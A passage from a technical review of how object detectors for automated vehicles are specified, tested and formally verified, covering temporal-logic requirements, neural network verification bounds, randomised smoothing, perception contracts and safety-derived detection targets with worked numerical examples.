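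BBSL was the more lenient test overall, with 92.4% of vehicles passing against 79.7% for IoU. It still caught 28 vehicles whose boxes passed the IoU test but would have left the car driving when it should have stopped. Of the 569 vehicles that called for a stop, the detector failed the specification on 131, or 23%, which is well above its overall failure rate.

That 23% does not estimate danger on the road, because the stopping zone is a fixed band of pixels whatever the car's speed, and this specification also requires a stop for a nearby vehicle outside the car's path. Tanaka and colleagues include the car's path in other versions of the specification. Their later paper, *Specification-Based Testing of the Image-Recognition Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), proposes measures of how thoroughly a test set covers the specification's conditions and the possible positions and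 sizes of objects.

### Requirements over time

As used in these tests, BBSL handles one image at a time, so it cannot express a rule about a pedestrian who disappears and comes back. Engineers usually write rules about time in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. But the versions common in control engineering describe a fixed set of signals, such as speed and steering angle, while the number of objects a detector returns can vary from frame to frame.

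*Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic* (Dokhanchi, Amor and colleagues, 2018) introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) for this purpose. A TQTL formula can refer to every object in a frame, store the time at which it selects one, and compare that object's class or confidence with later values. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) added image regions to produce Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which can also express that two boxes overlap or that one hides another.

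One of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' requirements is that an object must not change class once it has one. They checked this on a detector's output for six KITTI frames, covering a fifth of a second. An object labelled as a cyclist in the first two frames became a pedestrian in the third and a cyclist again in the fourth, so the output broke the requirement. The check needed no ground truth, but it did need object numbers that stay with the same object from frame to frame. They assigned these by hand and noted that some were wrong, so a violation can come from the tracking as well as from the detector.

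A requirement about disappearing pedestrians shows how such a formula works. In words, a tracked pedestrian must not vanish for more than *k* frames unless something hides them. In a simplified notation based on STPL:

□ ∀*p*: (*Ped*(*p*) ∧ *Inside*(*p*) ∧ *Gone*(*p*, *k* + 1)) → *Hidden*(*p*)

□ means "in every frame" and ∀*p* means "for every detected object *p*". *Ped*(*p*) is true if the object's class is pedestrian, and *Inside*(*p*) if its box is well away from the edge of the image. *Gone*(*p*, *k* + 1) is true if the object's number is missing from all of the next *k* + 1 frames. *Hidden*(*p*) is true if another object's box, in the same frame or the next one, overlaps the pedestrian's last box. *Hidden* follows one of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' requirements.

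The example below uses *k* = 2 and an invented sequence from a camera that records ten 1,242-pixel-wide images a second. The numbers are the left and right edges of each box, and all the boxes cover the same rows.

| Frame | Pedestrian A | Pedestrian B | Van |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000–1040 | 600–640 | 760–900 |
| 2 | 1002–1042 | 602–642 | 700–840 |
| 3 | no box | 604–644 | 640–780 |
| 4 | 1006–1046 | no box | 580–720 |
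| 5 | 1008–1048 | no box | 520–660 |
| 6 | no box | no box | 460–600 |
| 7 | no box | 612–652 | 400–540 |
| 8 | no box | 614–654 | 340–480 |

The requirement allows pedestrian A's absence in frame 3 because it lasts only one frame. After frame 5, A is missing for three frames in a row. A's last box was well inside the image, and the van was hundreds of pixels away, so the output breaks the requirement. A monitor would flag this at frame 8, 0.3 seconds after the last detection.

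Pedestrian B is also missing for three frames, but the van's box overlapped B's last box in frame 3, so the formula accepts the gap. This includes frame 6, when the van had already passed and B would have been in full view. A stricter formula could require the detector to find B again as soon as the van's box no longer covers B's expected position, but checking it would require predicting that position.

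The same kind of rule can find mistakes in labels. Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied their requirement about hidden objects to the 21 labelled sequences of KITTI's tracking benchmark, whose labels other researchers use to train and score their systems. They found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of the sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the check flagged three frames in less than two seconds.

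The logic does not determine *k*. *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, a poster from the project behind STPL, raises similar questions: for how many frames may an object have the wrong class, and for how long should a system track an object it cannot see? The answers depend on what the car does with the detections.

### A detector can pass and still miss people

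Suppose a third pedestrian stood in plain view at columns 200 to 240 throughout the invented sequence, and the detector never returned a box there. These misses would not violate the formula, because it only applies to objects the detector has found at least once. Writing requirements about boxes solves the grounding problem, but the requirements then cannot refer to people without a box.

A detector that never returns any boxes makes the objection stronger. It satisfies the formula, and it also satisfies every invariant because its output is the same however the image is altered. A classifier that always outputs "no car" would likewise have the same accuracy on the original and altered photographs, as long as both sets contained the same share of cars.

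This can also happen less obviously with a working detector. Another of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' requirements applies when a pedestrian is detected with a confidence above 0.8. For the next second, the detection's confidence must not fall below 0.7, and no other box may overlap the pedestrian's box. The six KITTI frames satisfy this requirement only because no pedestrian in them scores above 0.8. Listing it as "met" would be correct but would provide no evidence about the detector.

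Researchers who write partial requirements can accept all of this, because they do not claim that the requirements fully define good detection. A violation still proves that something failed. When pedestrian A vanishes, either the system lost a real person or the earlier boxes marked someone who was not there. An engineer can conclude this without defining "pedestrian" or labeling any of the eight frames. Salay and Czarnecki therefore treat a violation on the road as a sign of a fault that can trigger a safe response.

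This defence works only if every correct output satisfies the requirement, and many proposed requirements don't meet that condition. For example, pedestrian A might have walked behind a tree, which the detector has no class for, or got into a parked car. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) used a stricter rule to monitor a YOLO detector in a driving simulator. Under this rule, any object detected away from the edges of the image with a confidence above 0.8 must also have been detected in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. Even a perfect detector would break this rule whenever it confidently detected somebody stepping out from behind a van. The published measurements cover the monitor's speed, about half a millisecond per frame with ten objects, but not how many of its alarms were real faults.

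The requirement about invisible noise is more reliable because it doesn't depend on what people in the street might do. For rules that fall between these cases, engineers have to judge how often legitimate exceptions occur before letting the rules trigger the brakes.

Partial requirements are therefore much better for showing that a detector is bad than for showing that it is good. Testers still need images in which people are labelled to find those a detector never detects. Tanaka and colleagues used such labels, so a detector that returned nothing would have failed their tests. Salay and Czarnecki pair their partial specification with requirements on the data because the specification alone leaves the same gap.

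Even a requirement with no exceptions is hard to confirm by testing. Hu and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that tests can find counterexamples, but only formal verification can show that there are none.

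## Proving properties of a trained detector

Testers can check whether faint noise changes a detector's output only by trying noisy images one at a time, and there are too many to try them all. A colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, which is tiny for a car's camera, consists of 8,112 numbers. If each number can stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level out of 256, there are 3 to the power 8,112 possible images, a number with more than 3,800 digits.

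Formal verification replaces these trials with one mathematical proof. This is possible because a trained network, however unreadable, is an exactly known formula made of multiplications, additions and a few simple non-linear steps. The usual property is robustness around a chosen image *x*, with a limit *ε* on the change to each pixel value:

for every *x′*: if |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every *i*, then *F*(*x′*) satisfies *post*

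This has the same form as a partial specification. If *x* is a labelled image, *post* can be the condition that the detector's box still overlaps the true one, so a detector that never returns a box fails.

### Passing bounds through the layers

A verifier starts with a range for each pixel value and computes a range for every number in the next layer. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. To find the largest possible sum, the verifier takes the upper end of an input's range where the weight is positive and the lower end where it is negative. Most units then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Repeating this layer by layer gives output ranges that contain every output the network could return.

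The ranges can be too wide. Suppose a network has two input pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and its output is ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Each difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each ReLU gives at most 0.2, and the verifier's upper bound on the output is 0.4. The true maximum is 0.2, because the two differences cannot both be positive. The verifier would therefore fail to prove that the output is at most 0.3, even though it is.

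Better verifiers track how each number depends on the pixels. For *z* between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(*z*) is at most 0.5*z* + 0.1. The two terms are therefore at most 0.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.1 and 0.5(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + 0.1. When these bounds are added, the pixels cancel, so the upper bound on the sum is exactly 0.2.

If linear bounds are still too loose, the verifier can use branch and bound, which splits a unit into two cases, one where its input is positive and one where it is not, and bounds each case separately. Every split can double the work, so verifying a large network can exceed any time limit. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on the field's annual contest, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) found that the best tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

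### From a bound on the edges to a bound on the overlap

With a classifier, the last step is easy. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is higher than the highest possible score for any other class, the predicted class cannot change.

A detector has no such single comparison, because nobody knows in advance how many objects an image contains, as *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) points out. Duplicate removal, where a detector needs it, can also make the output change abruptly. If two overlapping boxes score 0.81 and 0.80, a tiny change to the image can reverse their order and change which box the detector keeps, so a verifier has to allow for both outcomes. IoU is a ratio of areas and therefore nonlinear, while most verifiers handle only linear properties. Camera images also contain far more pixel values than the small images on which researchers developed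 these methods.

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, addresses the IoU problem for a detector that finds a runway from an approaching aircraft. An existing verifier computes a range for each edge of the box, and the paper's method then finds the lowest IoU that those ranges allow. The IoU falls as an edge moves away from its true position, so the worst box always has each edge at one end of its range. With four edges, that leaves 16 boxes to check. If the ranges of two opposite edges meet, the box can shrink to nothing, and the lowest IoU is zero.

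Suppose a verifier has proved that no edge of a box can move by more than 5 pixels, and that the box matched the true one exactly before the image changed. The result depends heavily on the size of the box:

| Movement of the edges | IoU, box of 100 × 200 pixels | IoU, box of 10 × 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| All four move inwards by 5 | 0.855 | 0 |
| All four move outwards by 5 | 0.866 | 0.33 |
| The whole box moves 5 right and 5 down | 0.863 | 0.23 |

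For the nearby pedestrian, the worst-case IoU is 90 × 190 / 20,000, or about 0.86, well above the common threshold of 0.5. For the distant pedestrian, the same proof guarantees no overlap, because the left and right edges can meet in the middle. Keeping the small box's IoU at 0.5 or more would require a proof that its edges stay within about 1.9 pixels.

Finding the exact minimum intersection over union gives a much tighter bound than the simpler method of bounding the intersection and the area of the predicted box separately. For the large box, the simpler method would combine the smallest intersection, 17,100, with the largest predicted area, 23,100, even though no single predicted box can have both. The resulting bound is 17,100 / (20,000 + 23,100 − 17,100), or 0.66.

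Cohen and colleagues compared the two methods on 40 synthetic images of one airport, each 256 by 256 pixels. The network had three convolutional layers and three ordinary ones, and returned exactly one box. They counted an image as certified if the IoU could not fall below 0.5, and obtained these shares with the same linear bounds inside the network:

| Largest noise per pixel value | Certified, simple IoU bound | Certified, exact IoU bound |
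|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |

The method could not certify any images when it used plain ranges inside the network instead of linear bounds. The detector may still work correctly on an uncertified image, because the bounds may be too loose to prove that it does.

These are very small amounts of noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness level is about 0.004, so the noise in the first row is a tenth of a level. The method did better when all pixels brightened together, certifying 66.7% of images for a change of up to 0.008, or two levels. On images from one approach, a brightness change of 0.002 could push the IoU down to 0.34. This instability appeared when the aircraft was too far away, as the arithmetic suggests.

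### How large a detector the tools can handle

Ladner and colleagues' competition includes a benchmark derived from YOLOv2, an early detector in the YOLO family. The benchmark's designers replaced most of the network with a much smaller one and reduced the input to 52 by 52 pixels. The network still predicts five boxes in each of 169 grid cells. The property to be proved is that, for every permitted change to the image, at least one box continues to predict the same object with a confidence above a set threshold.

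The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved this in 66 of 72 cases. The time limit averaged five minutes per case on a machine with one data-centre graphics card. A deliberately simple verifier, entered as a baseline, proved eight. No tool found a counterexample for any of the 72.

This is good progress on a hard problem, but the benchmark leaves out much of what makes detection difficult. The property applies to the network's raw output, before duplicate removal. It also permits any number of new false boxes, so a detector could satisfy it and still make the car brake for objects that aren't there. A 1,242 by 375 image like those in the KITTI driving recordings has 172 times as many pixels as a benchmark image. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors more robust, describes formal verification as "not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets".

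The difficulty of a proof depends on how many pixels may change, by how much, and how sharply the network's output responds, not just on the number of parameters. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 18 times as many as SMIRK's detector has, though some of these cases allowed only one pixel to change.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One small classifier in the competition, trained against changes of up to 2 brightness levels, had an accuracy of 83.5% on unaltered images, and a verifier could guarantee correct answers on 66.0% of the test images. The version trained against changes of up to 8 levels had an accuracy of 57.2%, with 35.5% guaranteed.

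A proof's reliability also depends on the software that produced it. The organisers penalised 8 of the 13 tools for wrong answers or missing counterexamples on the main benchmarks. They penalised α,β-CROWN once and another tool, NeuralSAT, 94 times. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, received no such penalty. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for tools to output proofs, which a separate program could then check.

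### Certificates from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of size by treating the network as a closed box. It runs the network on many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, and takes the most common answer. For a classifier, *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such certificates, gives the size of change that cannot alter this answer:

*r* = (*σ* / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

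Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, and *p*₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With *σ* = 0.25, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, *r* is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32. Both bounds are estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level.

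The size of a change in this formula is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. A change of size 0.32 could shift one pixel value by about 80 brightness levels, or all 1.4 million values in a KITTI image by less than a tenth of a level each.

Median smoothing extends the idea to detectors by taking the median of each box coordinate over the noisy copies. For any network, if the image changes by at most half of *σ*, the median must stay between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the values from the original image's noisy copies. For example, if those percentiles for a pedestrian's left edge are columns 398 and 403, the smoothed edge must stay between those columns.

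*LipSSD* calls median smoothing attractive because it covers both boxes and classes, but difficult to deploy where a fast response is critical. If one run of the detector takes 10 milliseconds, running it on a thousand copies of an image one after another takes 10 seconds. A car at 70 km/h travels 194 metres in that time. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed detector, so it would not hold if a carmaker computed it in the laboratory and then ran the ordinary detector in the car.

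### Fog, rotation and moving cameras

Roads rarely change each pixel independently by a tiny amount, and critics of these proofs have a good point here. Fog changes all the pixels together and by a lot. In a simple model, haze of strength *h* mixes each pixel value *x* with the fog's colour *c*:

*x′* = (1 − *h*)*x* + *hc*

With white fog (*c* = 1) and *h* = 0.5, a dark pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.6, a change of about 100 brightness levels. A proof that covers changes of up to a tenth of a level does not apply to this image. Raising *ε* to 0.4 would not help, because the permitted images would then include many in which the pedestrian has disappeared.

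Verifiers can instead consider only the images that the haze formula can produce. The formula has one unknown, *h*, however many pixels the image contains, so a verifier can divide the range of *h* into short steps and prove the property for each separately. Researchers call changes like haze semantic because they correspond to something in the scene. Results on problems with few unknowns are encouraging. One of Ladner and colleagues' benchmarks uses a YOLO network with only two varying inputs, and four tools settled all 39 cases, proving 11 and refuting 28. In another, one network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits for a second network to classify, and several tools settled all 72 cases for the classifier.

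The permitted changes can still be very small. One benchmark tests whether a classifier of indoor objects gives the same answer when the camera moves. The leading tools proved 93 of 100 cases, but the movement was typically limited to 0.01 millimetres and the rotation to 0.00025 degrees. A car at 70 km/h covers 0.01 millimetres in about half a microsecond. For detectors, *COMMIT* (2024) computes a lower bound on IoU under semantic changes for systems that combine several sensors. It divides the smallest possible intersection by the largest possible union, so the bound can be as conservative as the calculation that gave 0.66 instead of 0.86.

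The best-known example for road vehicles comes from the British Standards Institution (BSI). *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a YOLO detector for traffic signs that must reach an mAP of at least 0.9. The chosen model met this requirement up to a haze strength of 0.5. Hawkins attributes the result to DeepCert, a method that he says provides both test evidence and formal verification.

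The 2021 DeepCert paper covers image classifiers, as its title states. A proof that a classifier keeps its label does not bound the position of a box or the mAP, which also depends on missed signs, false detections and the ranking of detections across a whole test set. Hawkins does not explain how the method was extended to cover box positions and mAP, or which part of the haze result is proof and which is testing, so it is safer to treat the 0.5 as a test result.

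Even a full proof about haze would apply only to the formula, which simplifies fog. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If its strength grows with distance *d* as 1 − *e*^(−*βd*), where *β* is the fog's density, then fog with a strength of 0.5 at 80 metres has only 0.16 at 20 metres. A uniform haze of 0.5 therefore doesn't match fog of any one density across the whole image. Engineers have to compare the formula with real photographs before they can turn a limit on *h* into a limit on real fog.

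Proofs about small changes still have value. Cohen and colleagues present stability as a minimal requirement, and a failed proof attempt sometimes produces a real counterexample. In a competition benchmark that tested traffic-sign classifiers with changes of 1 to 15 brightness levels, no tool proved any of the 45 cases, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36. The frost that people tolerated in Hu and colleagues' experiments altered photographs far more than these brightness changes.

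Even with perfect formulas for fog and unlimited computing power, these proofs would depend on labelled images. Each proof covers only one labelled image and variations of it, so proofs for 40 runway images don't cover a 41st image that falls outside those variations.

### Proving the car safe for a given perception error

Engineers can also leave the network closed and ask how wrong it may be before the car becomes unsafe. A perception contract is a bound on perception error under which the rest of the driving system can be shown to be safe. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* defines it as a rule *M* that lists, for each true state *x* of the car and its surroundings, the estimates that perception may return. The contract has two conditions:

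- conformance: for every *x* in *R* and every environment *e* in a stated set, *h*(*x*, *e*) is in *M*(*x*)
- correctness: for every *x* in *R* and every estimate *y* in *M*(*x*), *f*(*x*, *g*(*y*)) is in *R*

*R* is a set of safe states that the car must not leave. The function *h* now stands for the whole perception system, *g* for the controller, and *f* for the physics that produces the next state.

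A simplified braking example shows how the parts fit together. A car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. It takes ten images a second, or one every 2 metres, and brakes as soon as the estimated distance is 32 metres or less. Suppose the contract is that the estimate is never more than 5 metres above the true distance. Then every image taken within 27 metres of the obstacle triggers the brakes. Because the images are 2 metres apart, the first of these is taken more than 25 metres from the obstacle, so the car stops in time, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

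This proof works for any detector that meets the contract, and it needs no definition of a pedestrian. It also gives engineers a target measurable in metres. But they must still show that the detector's error never exceeds 5 metres anywhere in the ODD, and a missed obstacle breaks the contract because it produces no estimate. No verifier can prove that a full-size detector meets the contract in all weather. Engineers instead run the perception system in many known states, compare its estimates with the true values, and fit *M* to the observed errors. The proof of correctness therefore depends on the detector meeting the contract, which only test data support.

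*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* simulated a cruise control that used YOLO and a lane-finding network in conditions including rain and fog. The researchers learned the contract in reverse from data, so that each estimate gave a set of states the car might really be in, and made the controller act on the riskiest of them. Of 45 scenarios that had been unsafe, 33 became safe, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. The other 12 remained unsafe, and the researchers suspect that the learned contract did not fully conform to the real errors there.

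A probabilistic model can at least quantify this doubt. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible states into cells and uses recorded runs to estimate how often perception mistakes one cell for another. Because the data are limited, it gives each probability a range instead of a single value. For instance, an obstacle 26 metres away might appear to be 34 metres away with a probability between 0.1% and 0.4%. A program called a model checker then finds the highest chance of an accident that these ranges allow.

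That result applies to the environment where the engineers recorded the data. For a new one, Peper and colleagues collect further runs and calculate the probability that the new error rates fall within the old ranges. The guarantee therefore includes both a minimum probability of safety and a level of confidence in that minimum. In a hypothetical case, engineers might be 95% confident that the car completes a drive safely with a probability of at least 99%. If they moved the same car to a foggier region, the 99% would stay the same, but their confidence in it might drop to 40%.

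Peper and colleagues assume that the controller and the car's physics are known exactly, and their confidence figure depends partly on what engineers believed about the error rates beforehand. They tested the method on a synthetic route-following task and on "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. Both are much simpler than driving on a street with pedestrians, where engineers would need recordings from every kind of weather and traffic to judge how far to trust the model.

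## Deriving the detector's targets from the driving task

Some safety engineers want to derive all of a detector's targets from the needs of the car, like the 5-metre limit in the earlier braking example. In their view, a detector only has to support safe driving, so they start from the crashes they want to prevent and work out how often, how early and how accurately the detector must find objects.

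Hawkins works through an example for stop signs in his BSI use case. The example illustrates a process, not a production car, so the steps between his numbers matter more than the numbers. Stop signs are also an easy case because they always require the same action from the driver.

### From missed signs to a share of frames

A safety analysis of the whole vehicle under ISO 26262 first sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this limit by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. In a hypothetical case where the car may miss one sign per 1,000 miles and passes 500, the acceptable probability is 0.2%.

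The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the planner has many chances to react. Engineers decide how many detections of a sign the planner needs, and they use the car's top speed and worst-case braking to decide how far from the sign those detections must happen. Hawkins bases his first requirement on these considerations: the detector must correctly detect stop signs on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. He gives neither the permitted number of misses nor the calculation behind the 95% and the 80 metres, so a reader has to work backwards from these figures to check them.

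The 80 metres hold up at moderate speeds. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a paper from the US standards institute NIST, calculate the distance a car needs for a comfortable stop:

*d* = *s* × *r* / 3.6 + *s*² / (250 × *f*)

Here *s* is the speed in kilometres per hour, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction between tyres and road. At 30 mph with a reaction time of one second, the car needs 25.8 metres to stop on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25). By the same formula, the car can stop within 80 metres from up to about 61 mph on the dry road but only about 38 mph on the wet one.

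The 95% is a weaker link. At 30 mph the car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second takes 179 pictures. If the detector missed each frame independently with a probability of 5%, it would practically never miss a sign in all 179. But consecutive frames look nearly the same, so a sign that defeats the detector in one frame will often defeat it in the next. The requirement treats very different detectors alike, as this comparison for 500 signs and a wet road shows:

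| How the misses fall | Frames with a detection | Signs missed or found too late |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 95% | practically none |
| One sign in 20 never found, the others always | 95% | 25 |
| One sign in eight found only from 50.7 metres, the others always | 95.4% | about 62 |

Engineers can fix this by counting signs instead of frames. For example, they could require the detector to find 99.8% of signs in at least ten frames each before the car reaches its stopping distance. On the wet road at 30 mph, it would have about 65 frames to do this. This requirement follows directly from the permitted misses per 1,000 miles. Hawkins mentions the number of detections needed per sign but leaves it out of his final requirement.

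### False detections, metres and mAP

A car that stops for a sign that isn't there may be hit from behind, so the second requirement limits false detections. Where no stop sign exists, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". An engineer could read the 99% as a confidence score, which would allow the detector to report a non-existent sign in every frame with a confidence of 98%.

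The more likely meaning is that the detector must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames without one. That still allows a false detection every 100 frames, or about one every three seconds. A planner that waits for several detections in a row would ignore isolated errors, but false detections cluster for the same reason that misses do. If the detector mistakes an advertising board for a stop sign throughout a six-second approach, and the car passes one such board every ten minutes, the false detections still make up only 1% of frames. At 30 mph, they could cause 200 needless stops per 1,000 miles.

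The third requirement is that the system place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins then replaces all three requirements with a single target, an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs, because that score reflects all of them. He acknowledges that somebody must still show that meeting this threshold satisfies the original requirements. For the position requirement, he proposes to show that a box whose IoU is too low for the mAP target also breaks the 1.2-metre limit.

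That check runs in the wrong direction. To rely on the mAP, engineers would need to know that every box which breaks the 1.2-metre limit also has too low an IoU. Neither statement is true in general. Take a sign 0.75 metres wide at a distance of 80 metres and a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so that the sign is about 9.4 pixels wide in the image:

- If the box is one metre too far to the side, it lies 12.5 pixels from where it should be and doesn't touch the true box. The IoU is 0, although the position is within the limit.
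- If the box has the right centre but is 10% too narrow and 10% too short, the IoU is 0.81, well above the usual cut-off of 0.5. But software that estimates distance from the width of the box would place the sign at 88.9 metres, almost 9 metres too far away.

This method can estimate the distance to within 1.2 metres only if the width of the box is accurate to about a seventh of a pixel. A car can get a more accurate distance from lidar or a map, but then the IoU is no longer evidence about the distance.

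The mAP also doesn't show the balance between misses and false detections. Suppose one detector finds 90% of the signs and never returns a false box, while another finds every sign but one in ten of its boxes is false at every confidence threshold. Both have an average precision of 0.90 and would pass, yet the first misses signs in 10% of frames, twice as many as the original requirement allows. Raising the target to 0.95 would help a little, because average precision cannot exceed the highest recall the detector reaches. But the detector reaches that recall at its lowest confidence threshold, and the car will run at a higher one, where recall may be lower.

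Finally, the detector must reach an mAP of 0.90 over a range of conditions. There are four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, sign damage and occlusion, which makes 1,728 combinations. It is unclear from the wording whether the detector must reach 0.90 in every combination or only on average. If only on average, it could meet the target and still fail completely on half-occluded signs in fog at night.

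Most of this damage comes from translating the requirements, first from signs into frames and then from metres into IoU. A carmaker could avoid it by testing the requirements about signs and metres directly and using mAP only to compare networks during development. Deriving targets from the driving task also helps engineers decide what to do when a detector falls short, which a low score on a public benchmark does not. The chosen network reached its target only up to a certain strength of haze, so Hawkins suggests that engineers might renegotiate the requirement and have the car drive only in thinner fog.

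### Which objects matter, and how accurately

Targets are harder to derive for other road users than for signs, because road users move and the car may have to respond differently to each one. In *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving*, a dissertation at the Technical University of Darmstadt, Mori (2024) tries to derive targets for all of them without specifying the planner. Mori accepts a requirement as complete only if it has a measure and a threshold. The targets cover which classes the detector must distinguish, which objects it must find, and how accurately it must describe them.

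To define the classes, Mori goes through the German road traffic regulations. If drivers have different duties towards two kinds of object, the detector must tell them apart. For instance, a car may have to give way to a pedestrian but not to a wild animal. The regulations yield 39 categories, and differences in the danger of a collision, such as between hitting a moose and hitting a bird, add six more. Another 80 come from distinctions in legal texts and existing datasets. This is a principled way to decide which differences matter for driving, but it doesn't solve the grounding problem, since the regulations don't include a way to recognise a pedestrian in an image.

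An object counts as relevant if it could change which paths are open to the car. To calculate this, Mori needs only a few guarantees about the car, such as that it reacts within 1.5 seconds and can then brake at 7 metres per second squared. For all other road users, Mori assumes the worst case, in which they have the right of way and can accelerate in any direction at 10 metres per second squared.

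In a simplified calculation based on these assumptions, a car travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) needs 3.5 seconds and 35 metres to stop. In that time, an oncoming car that starts at the same speed and accelerates at the assumed rate covers 110 metres. The oncoming car is therefore relevant at distances of up to 145 metres.

When Mori applied the full method to nuScenes, a public collection of city driving recordings, only 10% of moving objects were irrelevant. Most of these were more than 50 metres away, but some objects remained relevant beyond 100 metres, and no single distance separated the two groups. A fixed range like the 80 metres for stop signs would therefore be unsuitable for moving traffic. However, few road cars can accelerate at 10 metres per second squared, and a rule that keeps nine objects in ten does little to help engineers decide which errors to fix first.

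The accuracy targets depend on the direction of an error. Placing an object too far away can cause a crash, but placing it too close may be harmless. Mori therefore prohibits the dangerous error and allows others within the limits of human perception, using the highest estimate of human ability where the research is uncertain. No detector can avoid overestimates completely, because every measurement has some random error. If distance errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, engineers would have to move every object 1.5 metres closer to keep overestimates to about one in 740. Too large a correction would cause needless braking.

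Mori also checked the requirements with a neural network that predicts where road users will go, and reports that the results support them. This check measures how detection errors affect those predictions, which is more directly related to driving than mAP is, but it does not measure whether the errors lead to crashes.

Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, had earlier proposed that each driving scenario should have its own detection range, time limit and bound on uncertainty. They prefer uncertainty to accuracy because a test score is only part of the evidence, and engineers also have to allow for doubts about the labels, the sensors, and how well the test scenes match the road. Their position paper contains no numerical bounds, but a later model supports setting targets by scenario. *Stochastic Modeling of Road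 Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found that the same probability of perception failure did more harm on open roads when the car was driving fast, and more harm at intersections when it was driving slowly. A single target for every situation, such as 95%, would miss this difference.

The first source of uncertainty on Czarnecki and Salay's list is the definition of the class, which raises the problem of ambiguous labels again. Engineers can calculate a target without defining "pedestrian", but they have to decide who counts as one before they can test a detector against that target.

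### Weighting errors by danger

Some researchers have tried to make the score itself reflect danger instead of setting many separate targets. An early approach gives a planner the true objects, then the detected ones, and measures how much the planned path changes. The best-known version, the Planning Kullback-Leibler Divergence of 2020, became part of the nuScenes benchmark. If the detector misses a parked car behind a wall, the plan barely changes, so the score barely changes either. Mori objects that the result is valid only for the planner used, that the planner may itself be wrong, and that nobody has supplied a threshold for acceptable performance.

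*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) uses explicit rules in place of a planner. The paper appeared online in December 2025, but Mori had already cited it as a 2020 work, and the detectors it tests are old. The score runs from 0 to 1 and starts from ordinary measures of detection and tracking. It falls if the detector finds an object late or misses one that will come closer than a safe distance. For a missed object, the metric estimates the collision that might follow and multiplies the score by 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death.

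In one scene, the detector finds five of nine objects and makes no false detections, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 56%. But its safety score is 0 because one of the objects it misses is a cyclist on a collision course. The researchers created the collision course by raising the recorded speeds.

The new score sometimes changes which detector looks best:

| Detector | KITTI recordings: mAP | KITTI: safety score | Simulated country road: mAP | Country road: safety score |
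|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

On the country road, RRC found only 14% of the objects yet received the highest safety score, which Volk and colleagues class as "very good". They explain that this scenario had only two objects, one of them too far away to matter. Their explanation may be right, but the score depends on multipliers and distances that they chose by hand, and they did not test whether vehicles with higher-scoring detectors crash less often.

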